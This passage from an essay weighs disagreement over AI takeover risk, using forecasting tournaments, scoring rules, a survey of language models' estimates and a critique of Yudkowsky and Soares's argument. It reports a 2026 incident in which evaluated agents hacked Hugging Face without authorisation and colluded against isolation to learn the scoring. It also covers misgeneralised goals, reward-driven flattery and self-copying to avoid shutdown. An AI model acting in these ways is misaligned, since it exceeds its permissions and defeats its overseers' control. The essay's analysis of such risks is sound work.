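The agreement on 30% and 40% is easy to overstate. The list of severe bad outcomes includes halving the population and making people very unhappy, even when people cause the harm using obedient AI, so someone could accept 30% for the whole list and still think AI takeover unlikely. The sceptics' three medians for separate periods also add up to about 40%, not 30%. Medians needn't add up, but the difference suggests that these figures are rough. The question closest to takeover, about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, produced a gap of 405 years, and three sceptics answered "never". Even on that question, some participants didn't think displacement would be bad.

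The last explanation was that the groups differ about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. This may be why eighty hours of reading, forecasting and discussion changed their views so little. A sceptic who thinks that long arguments about the future are usually wrong will treat even a good one as weak evidence, and hearing more arguments of the same kind won't add much.

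Differences in values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The arguments people give may not be the reasons they hold their views. But if the finding is right, the case for moving toward a peer's view applies, because the two sides disagree about what will happen. If they differed only in how much they minded the same expected outcome, there would be no differing forecasts to average.

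### What a lasting disagreement can show

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's credences and rationality. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is a problem in practice. The two groups plainly didn't meet it, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was irrational. People who start at 1% and 50% and treat every argument in exactly the same way will still disagree afterwards.

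It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The persistence of the AI dispute is therefore only weak evidence that something is especially wrong with the arguments or the people in it.

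This result is better evidence about how strong the public arguments were in 2023. If there had been a short, decisive case for near-certain catastrophe, 11 people who spent two months on the subject should have changed their estimates by more than a fraction of a bit, and a decisive case for near-zero risk should have brought the concerned group below 20%. People with confident views may be right that the other group was biased, but both sides can say this equally well.

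In 2023, informed people would probably be divided over AI takeover whether or not one was coming, so the division has a likelihood ratio near 1. But it does affect how far a person should trust their own reasoning. Suppose an alarmed person has an argument that makes takeover 95% likely, and would put it at 20% without that argument. If they trust the argument 90%, their credence is 87.5%. If they learn that about half of the people who studied the argument reject it, and lower their trust to 50%, their credence falls to 57.5%. A sceptic whose argument gives 0.1%, and who would otherwise say 5%, would go from 0.59% to 2.6% after the same change in trust. Their credences move closer together but remain far apart. This seems a better response than averaging, because it accounts for both Kelly's point that the arguments still count and Elga's that people can't simply assume they are the one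 who got it right.

The participants did trust other people's opinions, but mainly those of their own side. They were asked what they would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030. The concerned group said they would be much less worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their estimates at all. A sceptic who gives these researchers no weight when they are alarmed is at least consistent in ignoring them when they calm down. But this selective trust means that much of what looks like 22 separate judgements may depend on two circles of trusted people.

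### Whether sceptics know less

People who are worried about AI often say that sceptics aren't peers because they don't know the field. Field's survey is the main evidence for this. He asked the 111 people who took part how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

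People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

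The evidence for that is thin. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field asked people to agree or disagree with statements, not to estimate the risk numerically. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the terms and chose to work on the problem, so they alone could produce much of the correlation. People who find the danger implausible also probably don't bother to learn its vocabulary. And the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worried people don't understand the systems they fear.

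If ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, teaching people should change their minds. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their views, though five minutes of reading rarely changes anyone's mind. The sceptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject are a better test, and their risk estimates stayed near 0.1%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before a Harvard talk, newcomers put the risk about as high as people who had heard a great deal about it. That audience had chosen to attend, so the result doesn't refute Field. Still, people should check how much a particular opponent knows before dismissing that person as uninformed.

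### Counting opinions that share a source

Two people might each start with a 1% credence in AI takeover and end at 20%. If they found independent evidence, each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 25, and someone who learns what both of them know should be at 86%. If they read the same report, that person should be at 20%. Their stated credences are the same in both cases, so a listener can't sensibly combine them without knowing what evidence each is based on.

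Opinions about AI takeover often share sources. A reader might average the AI Impacts survey, a newspaper's "10% chance", a betting price and a colleague's guess. But the newspaper may have taken its number from the survey, the bettors have probably seen the survey, and the colleague may have read the newspaper. The reader would then be counting the survey up to four times, and would feel much surer than they would from the survey alone.

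A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two people, so that ρ is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If all of them are equally accurate, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred opinions are worth about nine. With ρ at 0.5 they are worth two, and adding another million people would make almost no difference, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

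Nobody can measure ρ for AI takeover, because nobody can know the errors without knowing the true answer. A listener can still ask each person what they would have said if a particular survey or book had never appeared. Those who would have had no opinion without it should count together as roughly one opinion.

### What 241 language models said

In November 2026, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena put the AI Impacts survey's extinction question, the version with no time limit, to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers. Each model got the same prompt five times at each reasoning level it offered, without web access. Each answer had to include a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause, and a short explanation.

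The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

A person who puts the risk at 1% and regards each model as a peer would have to move to about 10%, because the 241 models would far outweigh one human opinion. If the models count as a single opinion, averaging the two probabilities gives 5.5%. If the models mostly repeat what people have published, a person who has already taken those publications into account shouldn't move at all.

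The last description seems closest. Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgements. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including surveys of experts, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The narrow spread isn't reassuring, because the models would agree just as closely if they shared an error. Models released from March 2026 onward agreed even more closely than older ones, but their estimates weren't higher. One would expect this pattern if developers' training data and methods were becoming more alike.

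However, the models can't be copying one number. The published median for this question in 2023 was 5%, half of what the models gave. The later survey had a median of 10%, but it came out in September 2026, too late for at least half of the models. They may have picked up 10% from the survey's question about losing control of AI, or from the many people who quote that figure.

The link with price is the one result that might show the models doing more than repeating their training data. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. More capable models may assess AI's abilities more accurately, or they may just have retained more of what worried people have written. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates and mainly raised the top of the range, so it didn't settle which explanation is right. Kauk suggests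 testing whether the estimates persist when developers keep published ones out of the training data. If models trained that way still gave about 10%, including in other languages and with other wordings, their answers would be harder to dismiss as repetition.

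## Testing confidence against forecasts that can be scored

People's records on earlier forecasts might show whether they are good at judging the risk of AI takeover, if skill at predicting other events carries over. Collecting more opinions about takeover can't show this.

### How scoring works

To measure a forecaster's calibration, we group past forecasts by the probability stated and count how often the events in each group happened. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Anna gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. Ben says 60% on 40 of the mornings, and it rains on 24 of those days. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Cara says 95% on the days Ben says 60%, and 1% on the days he says 10%.

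Anna and Ben are perfectly calibrated. Cara is overconfident, because it rained on only 60% of the days when she was 95% sure it would. The Brier score combines calibration and knowledge in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecaster | Stated chances of rain | Brier score |
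|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% or 10% | 0.15 |
| Cara | 95% or 1% | 0.20 |

Cara knows as much about the weather as Ben, but her overconfidence costs her nearly all the advantage this gives her over Anna.

Forecasts of AI takeover can be scored at most once, and after a takeover there may be nobody left to score them. The outcome will also come too late to help people deciding what to believe now. It would still be evidence about whose estimate was better. The strength of that evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one person gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If humans still control their future at the end of the century, the ratio will favour someone who said 1% over someone who said 10% by only 1.1 (99/90), and over someone who said 95% by about 20 (99/5). That outcome would therefore be strong evidence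 against near-certainty, but would hardly help anyone choose between a low estimate and a moderate one.

### Why small probabilities need so many forecasts

We could instead check how well someone has forecast many other rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events a 1% chance, a rival gives each 0.1%, and none happens. Each non-event favours the rival by a ratio of 99.9/99, or about 1.009, so it takes about 330 of them to favour the rival by 20 to 1.

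| Estimates to tell apart | Non-events needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 32 |
| 3% and 0.38% | about 110 |
| 1% and 0.1% | about 330 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | about 3,300 |

The second row uses the median chances of extinction from AI by 2100 that experts and superforecasters gave in 2022. Even if each group had given the same figure for a hundred other unrelated disasters, and none had happened, the resulting ratio would be just short of 20.

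In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) conclude that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is "empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for a 95% chance that the first gets the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, each would have to make about a hundred million.

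Their numbers are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in skill, and partly because 99% of the events have true probabilities above 1%, where both would give the same answer. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough under either score. The habit is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has a thousand settled forecasts about events much like AI takeover, so a track record can't show that 0.01% is a better estimate than 1%, or the reverse.

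People also probably don't mean much by such small numbers. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

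### What forecasters got right and wrong after 2022

The most useful forecasting record for this dispute comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

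Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. Progress was faster than either group expected.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
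| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But faster general progress in language models would produce all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

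The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts about AI may therefore have been better partly because people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly.

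Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor people who expect little change, and they provide little evidence about who would recognize in time that a major change was coming.

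The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the best short-range forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than the worst.

The tournament results undercut an argument that sceptics often use. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if anyone's estimates of existential risk deserve weight, it should be those of forecasting experts, because past research found that they outperform domain experts. In this tournament the forecasting experts did not, and the outcomes that surprised them most were about AI. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, which had also seemed to favour the sceptics. That skill looks less relevant now that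 accuracy about real events has turned out to be unrelated to risk estimates.

The superforecasters' loss of credibility is no reason to trust the worried experts more. Those experts gave the AI outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%, and they were no more accurate overall. Someone can also predict that a machine will win a mathematics medal without knowing whether people could correct a dangerous machine. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that part of their worry came from a general outlook rather than from knowledge of AI.

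The missing correlation is itself weak evidence. Even with all 169 people included, chance could hide a true correlation of about 0.15, and accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real link harder to detect. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1.

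### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a trusted theory, or a good record of personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has seen anything like an AI takeover, and no theory predicts how well people will govern a technology that doesn't exist yet. That leaves personal judgement, whose quality nobody can check on events this rare. They point out that even among people who spent months on the tournament, the probabilities given by a fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

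Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right, but it applies to low estimates too. They suspect that the published figures are "vast overestimates" and say policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident of that either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, but a rule about who must justify a policy isn't evidence that the risk is small.

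The way scoring rules punish low forecasts is a weaker reason to suspect inflated estimates than it looks. These rules severely punish giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several values has a reason to report one near the top of the range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should have a credence of about 5%, the average of the two, and the scoring rule encourages them to report that credence.

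Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities to rare and unprecedented events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a site that publishes such forecasts. According to a summary posted under the piece, numbers also let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good reason to put numbers on AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't show that the same people will be right about takeover.

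Questions that are easy to score also tend to be less informative about takeover. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams, which they think are weak evidence of AI's effects on the world.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the more basic objection that a useful probability is one that observations can correct. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled that figure, the next records would have exposed the error. But if someone puts the probability of doom at 30%, neither doom nor survival would show that they were wrong. They can also replace one story about how AI causes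 disaster with another and keep or change the number as they like, since their beliefs only have to be consistent with one another.

The objection is strong against an estimate of 30%, but weaker against confident estimates. Survival past a stated deadline would be strong evidence against 95%, and a takeover would be overwhelming evidence against 0.01%. Consistency also demands more than the essay allows, because someone who has said how probable an observation would be with and without a coming takeover has already settled how much it should change their estimate. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether systems that pass safety tests behave differently once conditions change. Those tests can also correct a p(doom) if the person holding it says beforehand how far each result would move it.

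### Naming in advance what would change the view

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptics and worried participants in their adversarial collaboration how likely each possible event before 2030 was, and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability each person must assign to catastrophe if the event didn't happen. They describe two imaginary people to show what a good question would look like for each side.

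| | Worried person | Sceptical person |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens by 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The two people have different events in mind, one reassuring and the other alarming. Both obey conservation of expected evidence:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

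0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

The figures also imply the likelihood ratios each person is relying on. The sceptic must think the event has a 67% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming (0.2 × 3.37% / 1%) and a 19.5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of about 3.5. The worried person thinks the reassuring event is five times as likely if there will be no catastrophe. Anyone who finds these ratios implausible can dispute them directly, which is easier than disputing a bare "25%".

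Many popular topics failed this test. The median person in each group said their estimate wouldn't change at all if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if a law required companies to test AI systems before deployment, or if four peer-reviewed papers demonstrated AI systems pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation. One worried participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, so they would provide little information.

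The question that did most to narrow disagreement between pairs of opponents was whether, by the end of 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced AI models can plan how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. In 2023, the median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median worried participant put the chance of the finding at 25%.

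For one typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the conditional estimates were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If none does by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

An alarming result would move Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise and Blake's would barely change. They can expect to end up slightly closer only because both think the reassuring result, which would lower Yael's estimate, is more likely. Blake would treat proof that AI systems can survive and spread on their own as almost no evidence of danger, and should explain what would count as evidence.

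Blake might answer, as another sceptic did, that a system could pass "only barely", that having these abilities doesn't make it want to harm anyone, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen their controls. Some worried participants also said they would be *less* worried after such a finding, because it would mean testers had caught the problem by 2030. Others thought powerful AI arriving sooner would outweigh this. Each position is reasonable only if the person takes it before the result is known.

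### How likely were the incidents of 2026 on each view?

The autonomy question stays open until the end of 2030 unless a testing group reaches that conclusion first, but people can already test their views against what AI agents have done. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages and that many had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

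This resembles a failure that people worried about takeover had predicted, in which a system pursues a good score by means its developers never wanted. But the agents were doing tasks that called for hacking, their aim appeared to be narrow, and people remained in control afterwards. The autonomy question also remains unsettled, because breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that a system could keep itself running while people tried hard to switch it off.

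Hindsight makes it hard to judge how likely such an incident was under each view, so it helps to work out what the same estimates would have implied if no incident had occurred. The table does this for people who started at 25% and 1%, using three invented pairs of estimates.

| Chance of such an incident by now: takeover / humans keep control | 25% becomes | 25% would have become without an incident | 1% becomes | 1% would have become without an incident |
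|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 60% | 28% | 20% | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| 90% / 60% | 33% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 90% / 10% | 75% | 3.6% | 8.3% | 0.11% |

On the figures in the second row, a worried person whose estimate rises from 25% to 33% after the incident would have to lower it to below 8% after an uneventful period. Few worried people would have been reassured that much, because they could have said that the systems weren't capable enough yet or were behaving well until they had a better opportunity. The first row better describes anyone who would have reasoned this way, and the incident should move their estimate by only a few points.

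The third row fits a sceptic who would have thought the news very unlikely beforehand, perhaps because they believed AI systems only do what people tell them to. That sceptic should now be several times more worried and should drop that belief. A sceptic who had always expected badly contained agents to cause break-ins has much less reason to become more worried. The first two rows seem closer to the truth, because developers run many hacking tests and some containment was likely to fail even if people learn to control these systems.

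Forecasts from 2023 are a useful check on hindsight because they were made before anyone had this incident to explain. None of the questions that Rosenberg and colleagues asked matches it exactly, but one asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system by 2030 after it displayed power-seeking behaviour. The median sceptic thought this 5% likely and the median worried participant 30%. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would be 0.20% if it happened and 0.12% if it didn't, and the worried participant's would be 30% or 18%. Each person's two figures differ by a factor of two or less in odds, so people on both sides expected an event somewhat like this one to provide about one bit of evidence at most.

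Events after the repairs may be more informative, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could correct dangerous systems already in use. A sceptic who trusts companies to fix faults as they find them could write down how many similar break-ins they expect by the end of 2027, and how many would change their mind. A worried person could write down how few would make them less worried.

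## Examining two confident positions: near-certain takeover and near-zero risk

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human intelligence) "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. *IABIED Book Review*, written for readers of LessWrong, quotes this sentence as the book's thesis. At the other extreme, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran ended with a 0.12% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. People on both sides reached their positions after long study.

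### Making the claims comparable

The book's claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence. The sceptic's figure covers all outcomes by 2100, including nobody building it. A person could hold both views if they thought the chance of anyone building superintelligence this century was only about 0.13%. The sceptics in the collaboration didn't think that, since they gave a 90% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

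If we ignore takeovers by weaker systems, the two kinds of claim are related by

P(takeover by 2100) = P(someone builds superintelligence in time) × P(takeover by 2100 | someone builds it in time)

The table assumes a 50% chance that someone builds it in time.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover if someone builds superintelligence | 95% | 0.24% |
| Takeover by 2100 overall | 47.5% | 0.12% |

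The 95% is a round figure for a view that its proponents mostly state without numbers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a shorter statement of the same case, puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. He adds that Yudkowsky avoids giving such numbers, partly because his own estimates have been very unstable.

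The two sides also describe different events. The book predicts extinction, while the 0.12% estimate covers only extinction or a near-total collapse. A sceptic could therefore accept that estimate and still think a takeover with survivors is fairly likely. This section tests the bolder position that takeover of any kind is about 0.12% likely by 2100.

Suppose each side starts at 5%, about the median answer researchers gave to the extinction question in 2023, and treats it as a view formed before counting any of the arguments below. The likelihood ratios they need are

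to reach 95%: (95/5) ÷ (5/95) = 361, or 8.5 bits

to reach 0.12%: (5/95) ÷ (0.12/99.88) = 44, or 5.5 bits

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that the book it reviews makes an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. From a starting probability of 5%, the book's claim would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361. The sceptic's claim would need a ratio of 44, which is lower but still high for arguments about the future. The comparison also depends on the starting probability. From 13%, each side needs a ratio of about 125, while a sceptic starting at 1% needs only about 8.

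### The book's argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that AI progress won't stop near human level. MIRI points out that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can give a system ten times the computing power by connecting more chips. These are good reasons to think that superintelligence is possible, but they add little to the conditional claim, which already assumes that someone has built it.

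The second premise is that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently. To finish a long project despite unexpected problems, a system has to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about chess, but whenever its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another way to try to win. A much more general system of this kind would treat people who tried to switch it off or change its goals as obstacles. Companies are building systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful, so this premise seems fairly likely to be true.

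The third premise is that the goals would be wrong. Developers adjust a system until it behaves well in training, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might care about red barns, smooth arm movements, or approving looks from its owner. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners without calories.

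According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book leaves out experimental evidence for this premise. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it.

The fourth premise is that wrong goals would be fatal, because of instrumental convergence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* specifies that, for this premise to hold, a wide variety of goals must lead to strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. It isn't enough that AI systems would seek some power or resources.

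The last premise is that developers get only one try. They can correct an AI's mistakes only until it is strong enough to take over, so methods they tested on weak systems have to work the first time on a strong one. MIRI compares testing weak systems to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power.

*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery analogy to explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so sure about a technology they say nobody understands. You can be nearly certain that your number won't win because you have no idea which number will. If nearly all possible goals are incompatible with human survival, not knowing which one an AI will have is a reason for pessimism. *The Problem* likewise calls it a fallacy to conclude that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because we don't know the specifics.

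The lottery comparison shows that ignorance doesn't imply 50%. But training removes goals that lead to bad behaviour in training, so it isn't a random draw from all possible goals. The rarity of safe goals before training therefore isn't enough to tell us how likely a trained system is to be safe. Suppose only one possible goal in a million is safe, training always keeps the safe ones, and the system ends up with one of the surviving goals at random. If training also keeps one unsafe goal in 100,000, the system has about a 9% chance of being safe. If it keeps one unsafe goal in ten million, the chance is about 91%.

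CoinRun shows the same thing on a small scale. The coin was always at the end of the training levels, so training could not distinguish "go to the coin" from "go to the end". Varying the coin's position would have separated the two goals. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can leave a wrong goal in place, but it provides little evidence about how often broad training on human writing and behaviour would do so.

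### Five ways to avoid disaster

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this picture but thinks disaster could be avoided in five ways. Each estimate in the table assumes that the ways listed above it have failed. The replies are from Harms.

| Way to avoid disaster | Estimate | Harms's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | The book allows for this and hopes for a ban |
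| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | Today's systems look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | Several of the methods listed are ordinary training again |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | Five things must go right, and at 80% each that is only 33% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | It would have money, allies and access to laboratories |

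The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find this reassuring. He calls it insane that someone he considers a "rosy optimist" should put the risk at about one in forty, and he separately puts the chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%. In July 2026 he still called misaligned AI "certainly a serious risk" in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*. Reaching his estimate also takes little evidence. It implies a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligent agents, and moving from 5% to 2.9% takes a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

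Harms's main complaint is that this argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog says he conditioned each estimate on the failure of the earlier ones, but Harms thinks he didn't do so thoroughly. If we suppose that ordinary training has failed, for example, we can't count more of the same training as a reason for hope. Harms also thinks the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as one rogue system among many safe ones, or people gradually losing influence as they try to keep up with machines.

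Dividing a question into stages can also make a risk look too high. Someone could split the next century into years and decide that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence sounds reasonable for each, which compounds to a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

Most of these criticisms seem right, and we can check how much they matter. Harms would treat a ban as a case of not building superintelligence, whether or not a near miss prompted it. If we remove the first and fourth rows, which depend on people not building AI or shutting it down, the remaining numbers multiply to

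0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%

This is a fairer figure to compare with MIRI's 90%, which also assumes no aggressive policy response. If better methods were only 30% likely to work once ordinary training had failed, and a misaligned superintelligence were certain to win, the result would rise to 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Even if better methods never worked, it could not exceed 30%, the assumed chance that ordinary training fails.

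A reader can accept every criticism of the later rows and still be far from 95%, because of the 70% chance that ordinary training makes AI safe enough. To reach 95%, a reader has to put that chance below 5%, however pessimistic they are about the other rows. Including other routes to disaster could get around this limit, but then the case for 95% would depend on routes that the book mostly doesn't discuss.

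Harms gives two reasons for pessimism about ordinary training. First, when people reward a system for answers they like, it can learn to flatter them, as a version of ChatGPT did. Second, no training covers technologies that don't exist yet. For example, he imagines a person's mind copied into a computer and edited until it wants only to do accounting, and he doubts that any of a language model's training prepares it to treat such a being well.

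One reader objected that Harms had changed his standard, first criticising systems that break common-sense norms and then asking whether the AI model Claude has the correct view of population ethics. The reader suggested that an AI doing a person's job might only need to behave at least as well as that person and avoid irreversible mistakes. Harms replied that AI should meet a higher standard than people do because it may end up with much more power. Neither of them can cite a test of a system with that much power. This is good reason to worry, but it is hard to see how it could justify putting the chance of acceptable goals below one in twenty.

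### Parables, incidents and the charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers stories where it should offer evidence. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. In the chapter that explains why AI would have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but find almost no research on real systems.

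A parable can make an argument easier to follow, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a writer could invent it just as easily if the conclusion were false. Harms sees the stories, along with simple arguments, as help for readers new to the subject. That is a fair defence of the book's style, but the arguments still have to provide all of the evidence.

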